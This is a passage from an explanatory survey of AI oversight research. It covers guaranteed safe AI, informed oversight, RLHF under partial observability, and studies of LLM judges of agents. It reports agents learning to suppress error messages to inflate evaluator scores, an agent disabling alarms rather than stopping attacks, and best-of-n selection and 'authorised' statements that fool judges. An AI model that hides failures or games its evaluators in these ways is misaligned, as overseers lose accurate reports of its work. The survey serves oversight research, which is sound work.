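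*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the RSS rules for cars driving in line and proves with a theorem prover that no collision occurs. The method turns the model into code in a way that preserves safety, so the proofs also cover the code. If a model is still unproven, collisions found by testing its code reveal errors in the model. RSS as a whole also relies on an assumption about other drivers, as *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the rules as leading to zero accidents if *all* cars in traffic follow them. It adds that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts, so physics alone cannot determine it.

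### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems. The proposal combines a world model that describes how the AI system affects its environment, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. The model must cover every potential effect relevant to the specification, conservatively where feasible, but it does not have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system.

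They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. A proof about what the system can do in a conservative model would cover situations nobody thought to test.

People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them, as RSS does for the front car's braking. The guarantee can also be probabilistic. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000, so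 errors accumulate much as in the value-error bounds. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on a British programme based on these ideas, told a critic that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero.

The main objection is that nobody can show that a model of an open world is conservative. That would require knowing that nothing is missing from the model, and the fallen tree is missing because nobody thought of it. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that safety in an open world "cannot be proved", because a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

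Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, responds to Dietterich's objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, it might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which is much easier to establish than the exact temperature. Similarly, to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a human body. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, which is the false-alarm problem again. Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if observations depart from the model.

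Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was laughable to claim that such models are feasible and still tight enough to be useful, and that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The second point is too strong. Monitoring can support a conditional guarantee instead of an unconditional one: the system is safe as long as the model holds, and there is time to stop it if the model fails. This is useful on a power grid, where sensors can detect departures from the model early, but less useful where the first sign of the model's failure is a disaster.

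Dalrymple and colleagues also give two general replies. The first is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it shows only that other approaches face the same objection. The second is that an AI system has to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. But a model good enough for an attacker to carry out one successful plan may not be good enough for the evaluator, whose model has to cover every plan that might work.

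The two sides disagree less about well-understood systems. Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because language is too open a domain. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use such closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA started it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

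The programme's aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, explained that it had cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Under Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million set aside for that work goes instead to tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

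The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, but the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that conservative models of the physical world are impossible. But such models are also easiest to justify for software, because a program's possible steps follow from written rules. Ammann's thesis lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

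## What must an evaluator know when the agent knows more?

An agent often has information that its evaluator lacks. Suppose the delivery robot has a live camera on the bridge, while its evaluator knows only that the bridge is open nine mornings in ten. One morning the robot sees that the bridge is closed and takes the road. By the evaluator's figures, the robot has wasted 5 minutes, but it has saved 40.

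This mistake is more serious if the operator trains the robot on the evaluator's scores. The evaluator scores the bridge higher every morning, so the robot learns to ignore its camera and always take the bridge. Its trips then average 15 minutes instead of the 11 possible with the camera.

The evaluator could instead score each trip by its recorded delivery time. Training would then favour using the camera, but it would also favour anything else that shortens the recorded time, such as marking parcels as delivered before they arrive.

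### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls this the informed oversight problem. To reward good actions reliably, an evaluator must know everything the agent knows about how good they are.

Christiano's example is an agent that defends a computer system. The owner gives it a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. Training therefore favours any action that leads the owner to conclude that there was no attack, whether the agent stops attacks or disables the alarms that would reveal them.

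The owner cannot solve this just by watching everything the agent does. Someone who reads every bit that crosses the network learns almost nothing, because a sequence that looks harmless can do great damage. Christiano argues that a gap in the owner's understanding can hide an attack as effectively as a gap in what the owner sees.

The agent can come to know more than the evaluator because training adjusts it over many examples until it chooses well, and it may pick up regularities that nobody has written down. The evaluator may not find the same regularities even if it studies the same examples. Even an evaluator more intelligent than the agent may not know what the agent knows. For example, an agent told to write an original story might copy one from an obscure book, and a much more intelligent evaluator will still reward the copy if it hasn't read that book and can't search all the others.

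If the evaluator knows everything the agent knows, its rewards are sound. Let U(a) be the actual value of action a, and let the reward for a be the evaluator's expectation of U(a). An agent that maximizes reward picks a₁ over a₂ only if the evaluator expects a₁ to be better. Anyone who trusts the evaluator's beliefs over both the agent's and their own must also expect a₁ to be better.

Such an evaluator may be slow and expensive, which Christiano considers acceptable as long as it does not have to judge every action. If it costs ten times as much to run as the agent, for example, it should score fewer than one action in ten.

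### Rejecting what the evaluator cannot follow

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked Christiano online why the evaluator could not give a low score to any action it does not understand. Christiano replied that this would rule out many good actions. An AI system might propose a design for a particle accelerator and justify it with physics that no reviewer can follow. Approving the design is risky, but reviewers who reject all such designs permanently give up a large part of what the system could do for them.

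The rule is also hard to apply. The evaluator understands only some of each action's consequences, so there is no clear class of actions that it understands completely.

Dai also suggested that the agent could explain its actions. This helps when the evaluator needs to know why an action is good, but an agent trained to win approval has no incentive to mention an action's flaws, which the evaluator sometimes needs to hear about. A second agent could argue against the first, although Christiano considered it an open question whether such debates work. Some of what an agent knows may also come from patterns in its training data that are too complicated to explain.

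An agent's good track record on claims an evaluator can check is weak evidence about the claims the evaluator can't check. Suppose an evaluator checks a hundred of an agent's claims and finds them all true. The agent may always make true claims, or it may do so only when the evaluator can check them. Both hypotheses predict a perfect record, so the hundred checks don't change their relative odds. Dai worried that the second hypothesis could keep a probability of almost 50%. Christiano questioned that figure and added that an agent of the second kind is probably not catastrophic unless it also uses its unchecked claims to pursue some goal of its own.

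In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes a way for an evaluator to manage with less knowledge. If it is unlikely to detect a forbidden action, it can raise the penalty in proportion. For example, if the action gains the agent 5 points and the evaluator detects it one time in 1,000, a penalty of more than 5,000 points gives the action a negative expected value.

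The proposal requires that every case have some chance of detection and that the agent weigh the rare penalty correctly. Saunders acknowledges that estimating the probability of detection remains unsolved. If the true chance in the example is one in 10,000, a penalty of 6,000 points averages out to only 0.6 points and no longer deters the agent.

### What it means to be better informed

Christiano also tried to define what it means for an evaluator to know everything an agent knows. No evaluator could meet a definition that required its estimates to be closer to the truth on every question, because more information can make an individual estimate less accurate. On a frosty morning, an evaluator who has seen the thermometer will put the chance that the bridge is open at 0.7, while one who hasn't will put it at 0.9. If the bridge is open, the better-informed evaluator's estimate is further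 from the truth.

His definition therefore uses an observer who compares the two sets of beliefs. One set epistemically dominates another if the observer, after hearing what both imply about any question, always adopts the estimate of the first. In symbols, for any quantity X and any suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁(X) | Φ],

where E is the observer's expectation and E₁ is the expectation under the dominant set. An observer who hears 0.7 from the evaluator with the thermometer and 0.9 from the other will settle on 0.7.

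An evaluator is ascription universal if it dominates every agent in this way, whatever beliefs one can reasonably ascribe to that agent. These include beliefs inferred from the agent's code or memory, since the agent might hide something when asked what it believes. The definition excludes knowledge that comes from the work of interpreting the agent rather than from the agent itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything does not know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. No fixed evaluator can dominate every agent, because agents can be arbitrarily sophisticated, so Christiano allows the evaluator to be somewhat more powerful than the agent it judges.

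Dominance depends on the observer's point of view. Christiano would not consider an evaluator, Alice, universal unless he believed she knew everything he knows. Likewise, a company's engineers may be satisfied that an evaluator knows enough to protect users, but a user with different beliefs may disagree. Christiano considers this dependence a flaw in the definition and hopes someone will find a better one.

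The guarantee is also limited. An observer who considers the evaluator dominant does not expect the agent to trick it, but the agent may still do so by a lucky guess. And the evaluator only has to know what the agent knows now. An agent might follow the rule of behaving well until somebody factors a particular very large number. It doesn't yet know whether it will ever misbehave, so an evaluator that shares all its knowledge may not know either.

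### Must the evaluator understand the whole agent?

Dai's first interpretation was that the evaluator would have to examine the agent's internals and work out how it reasons. That would take so much work that agents trained this way could hardly compete with others. He later asked whether the evaluator needs to understand only enough to be sure the agent is not doing anything malign, which might be much easier.

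Christiano takes a position between the two, in which the evaluator must know which facts the agent knows, whether or not anything malign is going on, but need not understand everything about the agent. His example is linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. The fitted formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though the user would have found it much harder to design by hand.

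The evaluator of a delivery robot therefore needs to know that the bridge is closed, but not how the robot's software recognises a closed bridge in a picture. When it starts, though, the evaluator may not know which of the robot's many other beliefs also affect the value of a route. Even this narrower requirement could be hard to meet when the agent knows a great deal.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

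In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze mathematically what happens when an evaluator rewards an agent without seeing everything it did. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models. In RLHF, an evaluator compares pairs of records of the agent's behavior and picks the better one in each. A program infers from these choices how much reward each record deserves, then trains the agent to maximize that reward.

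Evaluators in this theory make occasional mistakes, but fewer when the difference is large. They choose the better of two records with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the difference in return and β measures how consistent they are. With β = 1, they choose correctly 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. The program can work backwards from these frequencies to the differences. If evaluators see everything, enough comparisons reveal the return of every record up to a constant, which is all the program needs to find the best policy.

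An evaluator may see only a log of what the agent did. Many sequences of events can produce the same log, so the evaluator forms a belief about which one occurred and judges the log by the average return of the possible sequences under that belief. If the training program assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it learns how good the events appear from the log and trains the agent to produce logs that look good.

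In the paper's main example, an agent installs a driver, which earns 1, and can then try to install the CUDA software. Success earns another 10, and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses a further r. A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried to install CUDA. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure.

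In this example, r = 1, h = 0.5 and the installation has a 50% chance of success. The return is 1 − 6 = −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for skipping CUDA, so the ambiguous log is worth −2 on average to the evaluator. An openly logged failure is worth −4. The three strategies compare as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average return | Average return as it looks to the evaluator |
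|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Skips CUDA | 1 | −2 |

The best policy logs errors, but RLHF trains the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates it by more. The definition does not require the agent to intend deception.

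A moderately suspicious evaluator does not prevent this. Hiding a failure looks better than logging it whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the agent learns to log errors only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that an ambiguous log hides a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with a simulated evaluator, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the threshold the formula predicts.

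### Too much suspicion also distorts verdicts

Suppose the installation has a 10% chance of success and the evaluator is 90% sure that an ambiguous log conceals a failure. The agent should skip CUDA, for a return of 1, but the evaluator estimates that return at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the result has an average return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, so that it doesn't appear to be hiding a failure.

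Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent reduces how much the evaluator underestimates its work, but does worse work as a result. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

In this example, no level of suspicion on the evaluator's part leads to the right policy. If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, the agent should skip CUDA, yet RLHF always trains it to try the installation. The evaluator's suspicion affects only whether the agent hides the errors.

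The paper's central theorem is that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways RLHF can go wrong, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The average return that the evaluator sees equals the true average return plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. If RLHF chooses a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, the apparent return minus the true return must be larger for the chosen policy. Compared with the best policy, the chosen one must therefore have either more overestimation (deceptive inflation) or less underestimation (overjustification), or both.

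An evaluator with a perfect model could avoid both errors. Lang and colleagues note that an agent's apparent performance matches its true performance on average if the evaluator knows exactly how the environment works and which policy the agent follows, and reasons perfectly. In the first example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors would recognise every ambiguous log as a failure and rate hiding errors at 3, its true value. It would not need the logs, since it could calculate the policy's average return in advance. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

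### Recovering the true reward

The program that interprets the feedback can also correct for what the evaluator did not see. To do so, it needs an accurate model of what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, so that it can attribute the feedback to those beliefs rather than to what actually happened.

Sometimes this is enough to recover the true returns, but not always. When the CUDA installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both successes have a true return of 11. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the feedback determines only their average, 11. Returns of 21 for success with errors suppressed and 1 for success without suppression would fit every comparison equally well, and a program that inferred these returns would train the agent to suppress errors.

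Lang and colleagues call the range of such alternatives the ambiguity. It consists of all changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log. If the only such change is zero, the feedback determines the true returns up to a constant.

In a small test of four cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, but a version that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. That version failed in the first CUDA case above, where the feedback leaves some ambiguity. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The other two successes came from an example about installing a different package, where the feedback leaves no ambiguity.

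The program does not need to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The simulation lemma gives a similar result for errors in a model of the environment rather than of the evaluator.

### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

The 2024 theory treats an evaluator's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which is far more than anyone has in mind when reading a log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these sequences with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. The return is the sum of the features present, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it.

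In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A program with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could have inferred that they approved because they thought the hand was grasping the ball, and rewarded actual grasping instead.

The model of an evaluator includes a list of features, how strongly each feature is present in each possible sequence of events, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after seeing each observation. The model can also restrict which combinations of likes and dislikes the evaluator could have.

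Suppose valid code is worth 1 and a vulnerability is worth −10. An evaluator who misses the vulnerability in a valid piece of code gives it a score of 1. If they never notice a vulnerability in any of the code they see, their scores contain no information about how much they dislike vulnerabilities, and a program could wrongly infer that they like them. But if they notice the vulnerability in one other valid piece of code and give it −9, the program can work out that a vulnerability is worth −10. It can then lower the first score from 1 to −9, even though the evaluator still hasn't noticed that vulnerability.

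This correction works only if the program has information about the vulnerability in the first piece of code. Lang and Forré's theory assumes that the designer already has this information. In practice, finding the features the evaluator missed may be the hardest part of the problem.

Nobody can write down an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a model that covers the true one can be enough. A covering model can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that is possible under the true model, and perhaps others. If it also leaves no ambiguity, any reward in it that explains all the feedback gives the correct returns.

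A covering model is therefore similar to a conservative model of the environment, but its extra possibilities cause ambiguity instead of false alarms. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The evaluator watches from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower. A model that allows a different reward for pressing in every position covers the evaluator's true model, but it is ambiguous because a reward of 1 in one position and −1 in its mirror image would cancel in everything the evaluator sees. Requiring mirror images to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity, and the model still covers the true one because the evaluator doesn't care which way up the grid is.

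For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using large general-purpose AI models to represent the features and the evaluator's beliefs about them. They hope these models already represent so many concepts that the evaluator's features are weighted sums of the models' features. That would be enough for covering if the same sums also reproduce the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré present this idea as preliminary and do not test it.

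### The designer now needs two models

According to these results, the evaluator can have a poor model of the environment, or miss important events, as long as the designer of the training process can work out what the evaluator believed. But the designer must then model both the evaluator and the environment.

What the agent learns depends on the evaluator's beliefs as well as on the environment. In the first CUDA example, an evaluator who is 80% sure that an ambiguous log conceals a failure trains the agent to hide errors, and one who is 85% sure trains it to log them. The software, the agent and the logs are the same in both cases, so a designer could not predict the result by studying only the environment.

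Beliefs also differ between evaluators and can change over time. If an evaluator learns that ambiguous logs usually conceal failures, h goes up, and a designer who still uses the old value will misread the feedback. Replacing one AI judge with another presumably creates the same problem.

Lang and colleagues mention ways to reduce the need for a model of the evaluator. A designer could arrange full observation in some cases, which takes more resources, and combine those judgments with ones based on logs. The evaluator could also ask the agent what happened, but this requires a way to extract what the agent knows and translate it into terms people understand.

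### When checking is easier than deciding

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku in a minute, even if it took hours to solve. The operator of a delivery robot can time its trips without knowing how it chose the route. If evaluators only had to check results, they could judge agents that know far more than they do.

This works only when the result covers everything the evaluator cares about. The delivery time, for example, does not reflect the delay the robot causes pupils at the crossing. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the evidence, unlike the agent that suppresses error messages.

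Showing the evaluator more of the agent's work sometimes restores the advantage. Suppose a Sudoku-like puzzle has many solutions and the agent hands in only half of one. An evaluator who solves the puzzle independently will probably find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the agent's half is correct. If the agent hands in its whole solution, the evaluator can easily check it.

It is harder to check that something is absent. Cryptographers use one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If an evaluator wants a string made by putting a secret number through such a function, the agent can reveal the number and the evaluator can repeat the calculation. If the evaluator instead wants a string that did not come from any such number, the agent could choose one at random, but it would have nothing to show as proof. The same problem arises when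 an evaluator wants a picture without a hidden message or a program without a deliberate security flaw. The agent that made the picture knows whether it contains a message, but the evaluator may have no practical way to find out.

Christiano has also argued, more optimistically, that if developers train an AI evaluator on the same data as the agent, there is no obvious reason why only the agent should learn to understand complicated plans. This is plausible for general knowledge, such as how attacks on computer systems work, but less convincing for what an agent learns or does during its task, such as what the robot's camera shows that morning or which secret number the agent picked. An evaluator cannot learn those facts from shared training data, so it needs access to the camera or to the agent's records.

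## How much do verdicts suffer when an AI evaluator is shown less?

In theory, an evaluator goes wrong when it cannot tell apart situations that call for different verdicts. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how often this happens with language-model judges. They gave a judge the same outputs twice, once with the material those outputs had to comply with and once without it, and kept the model, the scoring and the rest of the prompt the same. They call the judge without the material "blind" and the judge with it "informed".

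### Blind and informed judges

The study used seven public datasets, each with a known right answer for every output.

| Dataset | What the judge reads | What the blind judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Texts that an AI system wrote from passages | The passages |
| WMT-MQM | Translations | The original sentence |
| FRANK | News summaries | The article |
| IFEval | Responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as length | The instruction |
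| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue and summaries | The supporting facts |
| LLM-AggreFact | Factual claims | The source document |
| GSM8K | Solutions to arithmetic problems | The problem |

One RAGTruth question is about adding a second floor to a house. A judge that read only the AI system's non-committal answer found nothing wrong in three runs, but the same judge caught the error when it also had the passages.

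The clearest numbers come from three judges tested on 1,100 claims in LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it did far worse without the document than the cheapest did with it. Three models are too few to show that every judge needs the source, and a judge that already knew the facts might do well without it.

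Blind judges often err by being too suspicious. On the news summaries, the blind judge flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, the judge flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, but also slightly fewer of the false ones. A plausible explanation from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) is that a judge without the decisive evidence falls back on its prior beliefs and may penalise a valid but unfamiliar approach.

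Showing the judge the source does not always help much. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. In translations out of English, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it could read the original.

Some of the study's results depend on how a program matched the judge's complaints to the errors that human annotators had marked. On RAGTruth, the blind judge caught 65% of the errors and the informed judge 91% according to a lenient matcher, itself a small language model. Under a stricter rule, based on overlap with the quoted text, the figures were 95% and 92%. The stricter rule counts an error as caught if the judge quotes the faulty passage, even if its complaint is about something else, so it inflates the score of a judge that quotes nearly everything. No person checked the matches.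 The LLM-AggreFact scores are better evidence because they need no matching.

Kumar and colleagues also wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant experiments. They tested 81, and 32 met the bar they had set while 50 went in the expected direction. Outsiders cannot check when the predictions were written, because they were kept in a private repository. The contrast between blind and informed judges held up well, but most of the numerical predictions from theory failed. The study is good evidence that a missing source matters, but it does not provide a formula for how much.

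### A tenth of the source is almost enough

The informed judge found almost as many errors when it read only a small part of the source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it read the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which was enough to fail the standard the researchers had set.

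One would expect this if most of the source is irrelevant to the verdict. But a program had to search the whole source to find those sentences, so the evaluation system still needs access to all of it, even though the judge can read less.

Adding material can also make a judge worse. When the researchers replaced the true source with one from a different question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with the blind judge's 12.4. By contrast, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that irrelevant information made little difference to judges of whether a request is safe, while correct background information changed their verdicts a great deal. The results may differ because a safety judge can disregard a note on an unrelated subject, whereas a judge that checks an answer against the wrong source will find no support for it.

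Even correct material can mislead the judge. Developers often have a reference answer and might give the judge that instead of the source. For the news summaries, a correct summary written by a person helped no more than giving the judge no supporting material, with a balanced accuracy of 0.552. Adding that summary to the article lowered the judge's score from 0.769 to 0.618. Good summaries differ in what they include, and the judge seems to have treated true sentences as errors because the reference summary left them out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer worked better than the source, at 0.919 against 0.852.

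### Judges that rely on someone who has read the text

Two older studies tested whether a judge can make up for not having read a text by listening to AI systems that have. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. In a debate, two AI systems that could read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge verified quotations. In a consultancy, the researchers assigned one system an answer to argue for, and that answer was wrong half the time.

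| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

For the language-model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between having only the question and having the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on three article-based tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article. They also tested a lone adviser that chose which answer to defend. Judges were about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right.

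The models in both studies are long out of date, so we can infer little about current judges from the percentages. The experiments also test only judges who lack facts because they haven't seen the story. A judge of an expert may have all the facts and still fail to follow the reasoning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore used a subject in which the judges had no expertise. It also recorded their beliefs before each debate, to separate what they learned from what they already knew. The result, stated in the title, is less encouraging for AI judges than the 2024 figures.

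### The agent's record and the state it leaves behind

An evaluator that isn't shown the steps an agent took or what it changed may lack the evidence to judge it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

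The judge flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it was reading exactly the same text, so its flags did not show that it could detect the faults. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. The instruction also mattered. For a judge that could see every step but had to assess only the reply, the gap between the flag rates for faulty and correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100.

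A full record of an agent's steps can still leave things out. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a judge that read an agent's record with one that could only inspect the final state, meaning the files, accounts and settings the agent left behind. Both judges gave a verdict on 127 real cases of harm. Both caught 66 of them, only the judge that inspected the final state caught 33, only the judge that read the record caught 10, and neither caught 18.

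In one case, an agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy. The record showed an ordinary edit, and only the judge that inspected the browser profile detected the substitution. But that judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. It also missed agents that followed a malicious instruction without changing anything.

Flagging a case whenever either judge flagged it caught 86% of the harms, compared with 60% for the judge that saw only the record and 78% for the judge that saw only the final state. It also raised more false alarms, 15 in 86 harmless cases compared with 6 for the record judge. Giving one judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than expected. On a set of desktop tasks, it caught 69% of the harms, compared with 77% for the two separate judges together. With a record to read, it also made only about half as many checks as the judge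 without one, 12.6 per case instead of 24.1.

An evaluator with access to the environment can still give a bad verdict. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 records of agents searching the web, managing data and using office software. Being able to query the environment raised the judges' F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, by 0.13 on average. They still reached only 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

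### When a system acts on the verdicts

A wrong verdict does more damage if something acts on it. Kumar and colleagues sent the judge's complaints about each response back to the model that wrote it and let the model revise. A program then counted how many constraints the revised versions satisfied, out of 1,664 across 1,080 IFEval responses.

| Feedback before the revision | Constraints satisfied afterwards |
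|---|---|
| Complaints from the blind judge | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Complaints from the informed judge | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed constraints | 90% |

The original responses satisfied 84% of the constraints, so the blind judge's feedback was worse than none. It led the model to fix 90 constraints and break 331. With only an instruction to revise, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. The blind judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the model broke the other 146 while trying to fix something else. In a test on 300 responses, three rounds of this feedback lowered the share of satisfied constraints from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

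This blind judge was not shown the instruction at all, a harsher condition than most real uses. But when it was shown the user's request without the constraints, as if a developer had put them in a separate prompt, its feedback still caused a loss of 8 percentage points. Showing the judge 63% of the constraints turned a loss of 12 points into a gain of 4.2, nearly the 4.8 it achieved with all of them.

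The harm was less clear on other tasks. In question answering, where the blind judge lacked only the source, correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, but a bare instruction to revise also lowered them, to 74%. In arithmetic, that instruction was the worst feedback and cut correct solutions from 88% to 69%, probably because the model had nothing to check its work against and changed answers that were already right.

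### Searching for the judge's mistakes

The revising model treated the judge's complaints as correct. An agent that selects its outputs for high scores is a harder problem, because the selection favours outputs that the judge overrates.

Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a falsehood so convincing that the judge scores it above every honest answer. If the agent submits one answer at random, the chance of such a falsehood is 0.1%. If it writes 1,000 answers and submits the one with the highest score, the chance is

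1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The judge is no worse than before, and a test on ordinary answers would still show it to be almost always right.

Khan and colleagues saw a milder form of this in consultancies. They generated several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. This made the lone adviser better at defending wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell. In debates, the same selection raised accuracy because the side with the right answer gained more from it. An opponent who has read the same story can point out a false claim before the judge relies on it. Kenton and colleagues also found this benefit in debates, but it was smaller.

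The wording of a record can also sway a judge. Setia and colleagues had an agent perform the same harmful action under different instructions. A judge that read the record caught the action in 4 of 6 runs, but in only 1 of 6 after the researchers added a statement that it was authorised. A judge that checked the final state caught it every time. Six runs are too few to be sure of the effect, but anyone who can write the agent's prompt could try adding such a statement.

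### When the score leaves out something people value

A score can do harm by leaving things out, even if it measures everything it covers perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of quantities that people care about. More of any of them is better, but resources are limited, so eventually one can grow only at the expense of another. The agent's score covers only some of these quantities.

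They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted quantity will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Limited resources mean that the squares of these four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. The score covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero.

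| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the omission is harmless, and the true value rises with the score. After the second row, each gain in the score lowers the true value. The last step raises the score by 0.14 but uses up 2 units of diversity and well-being.

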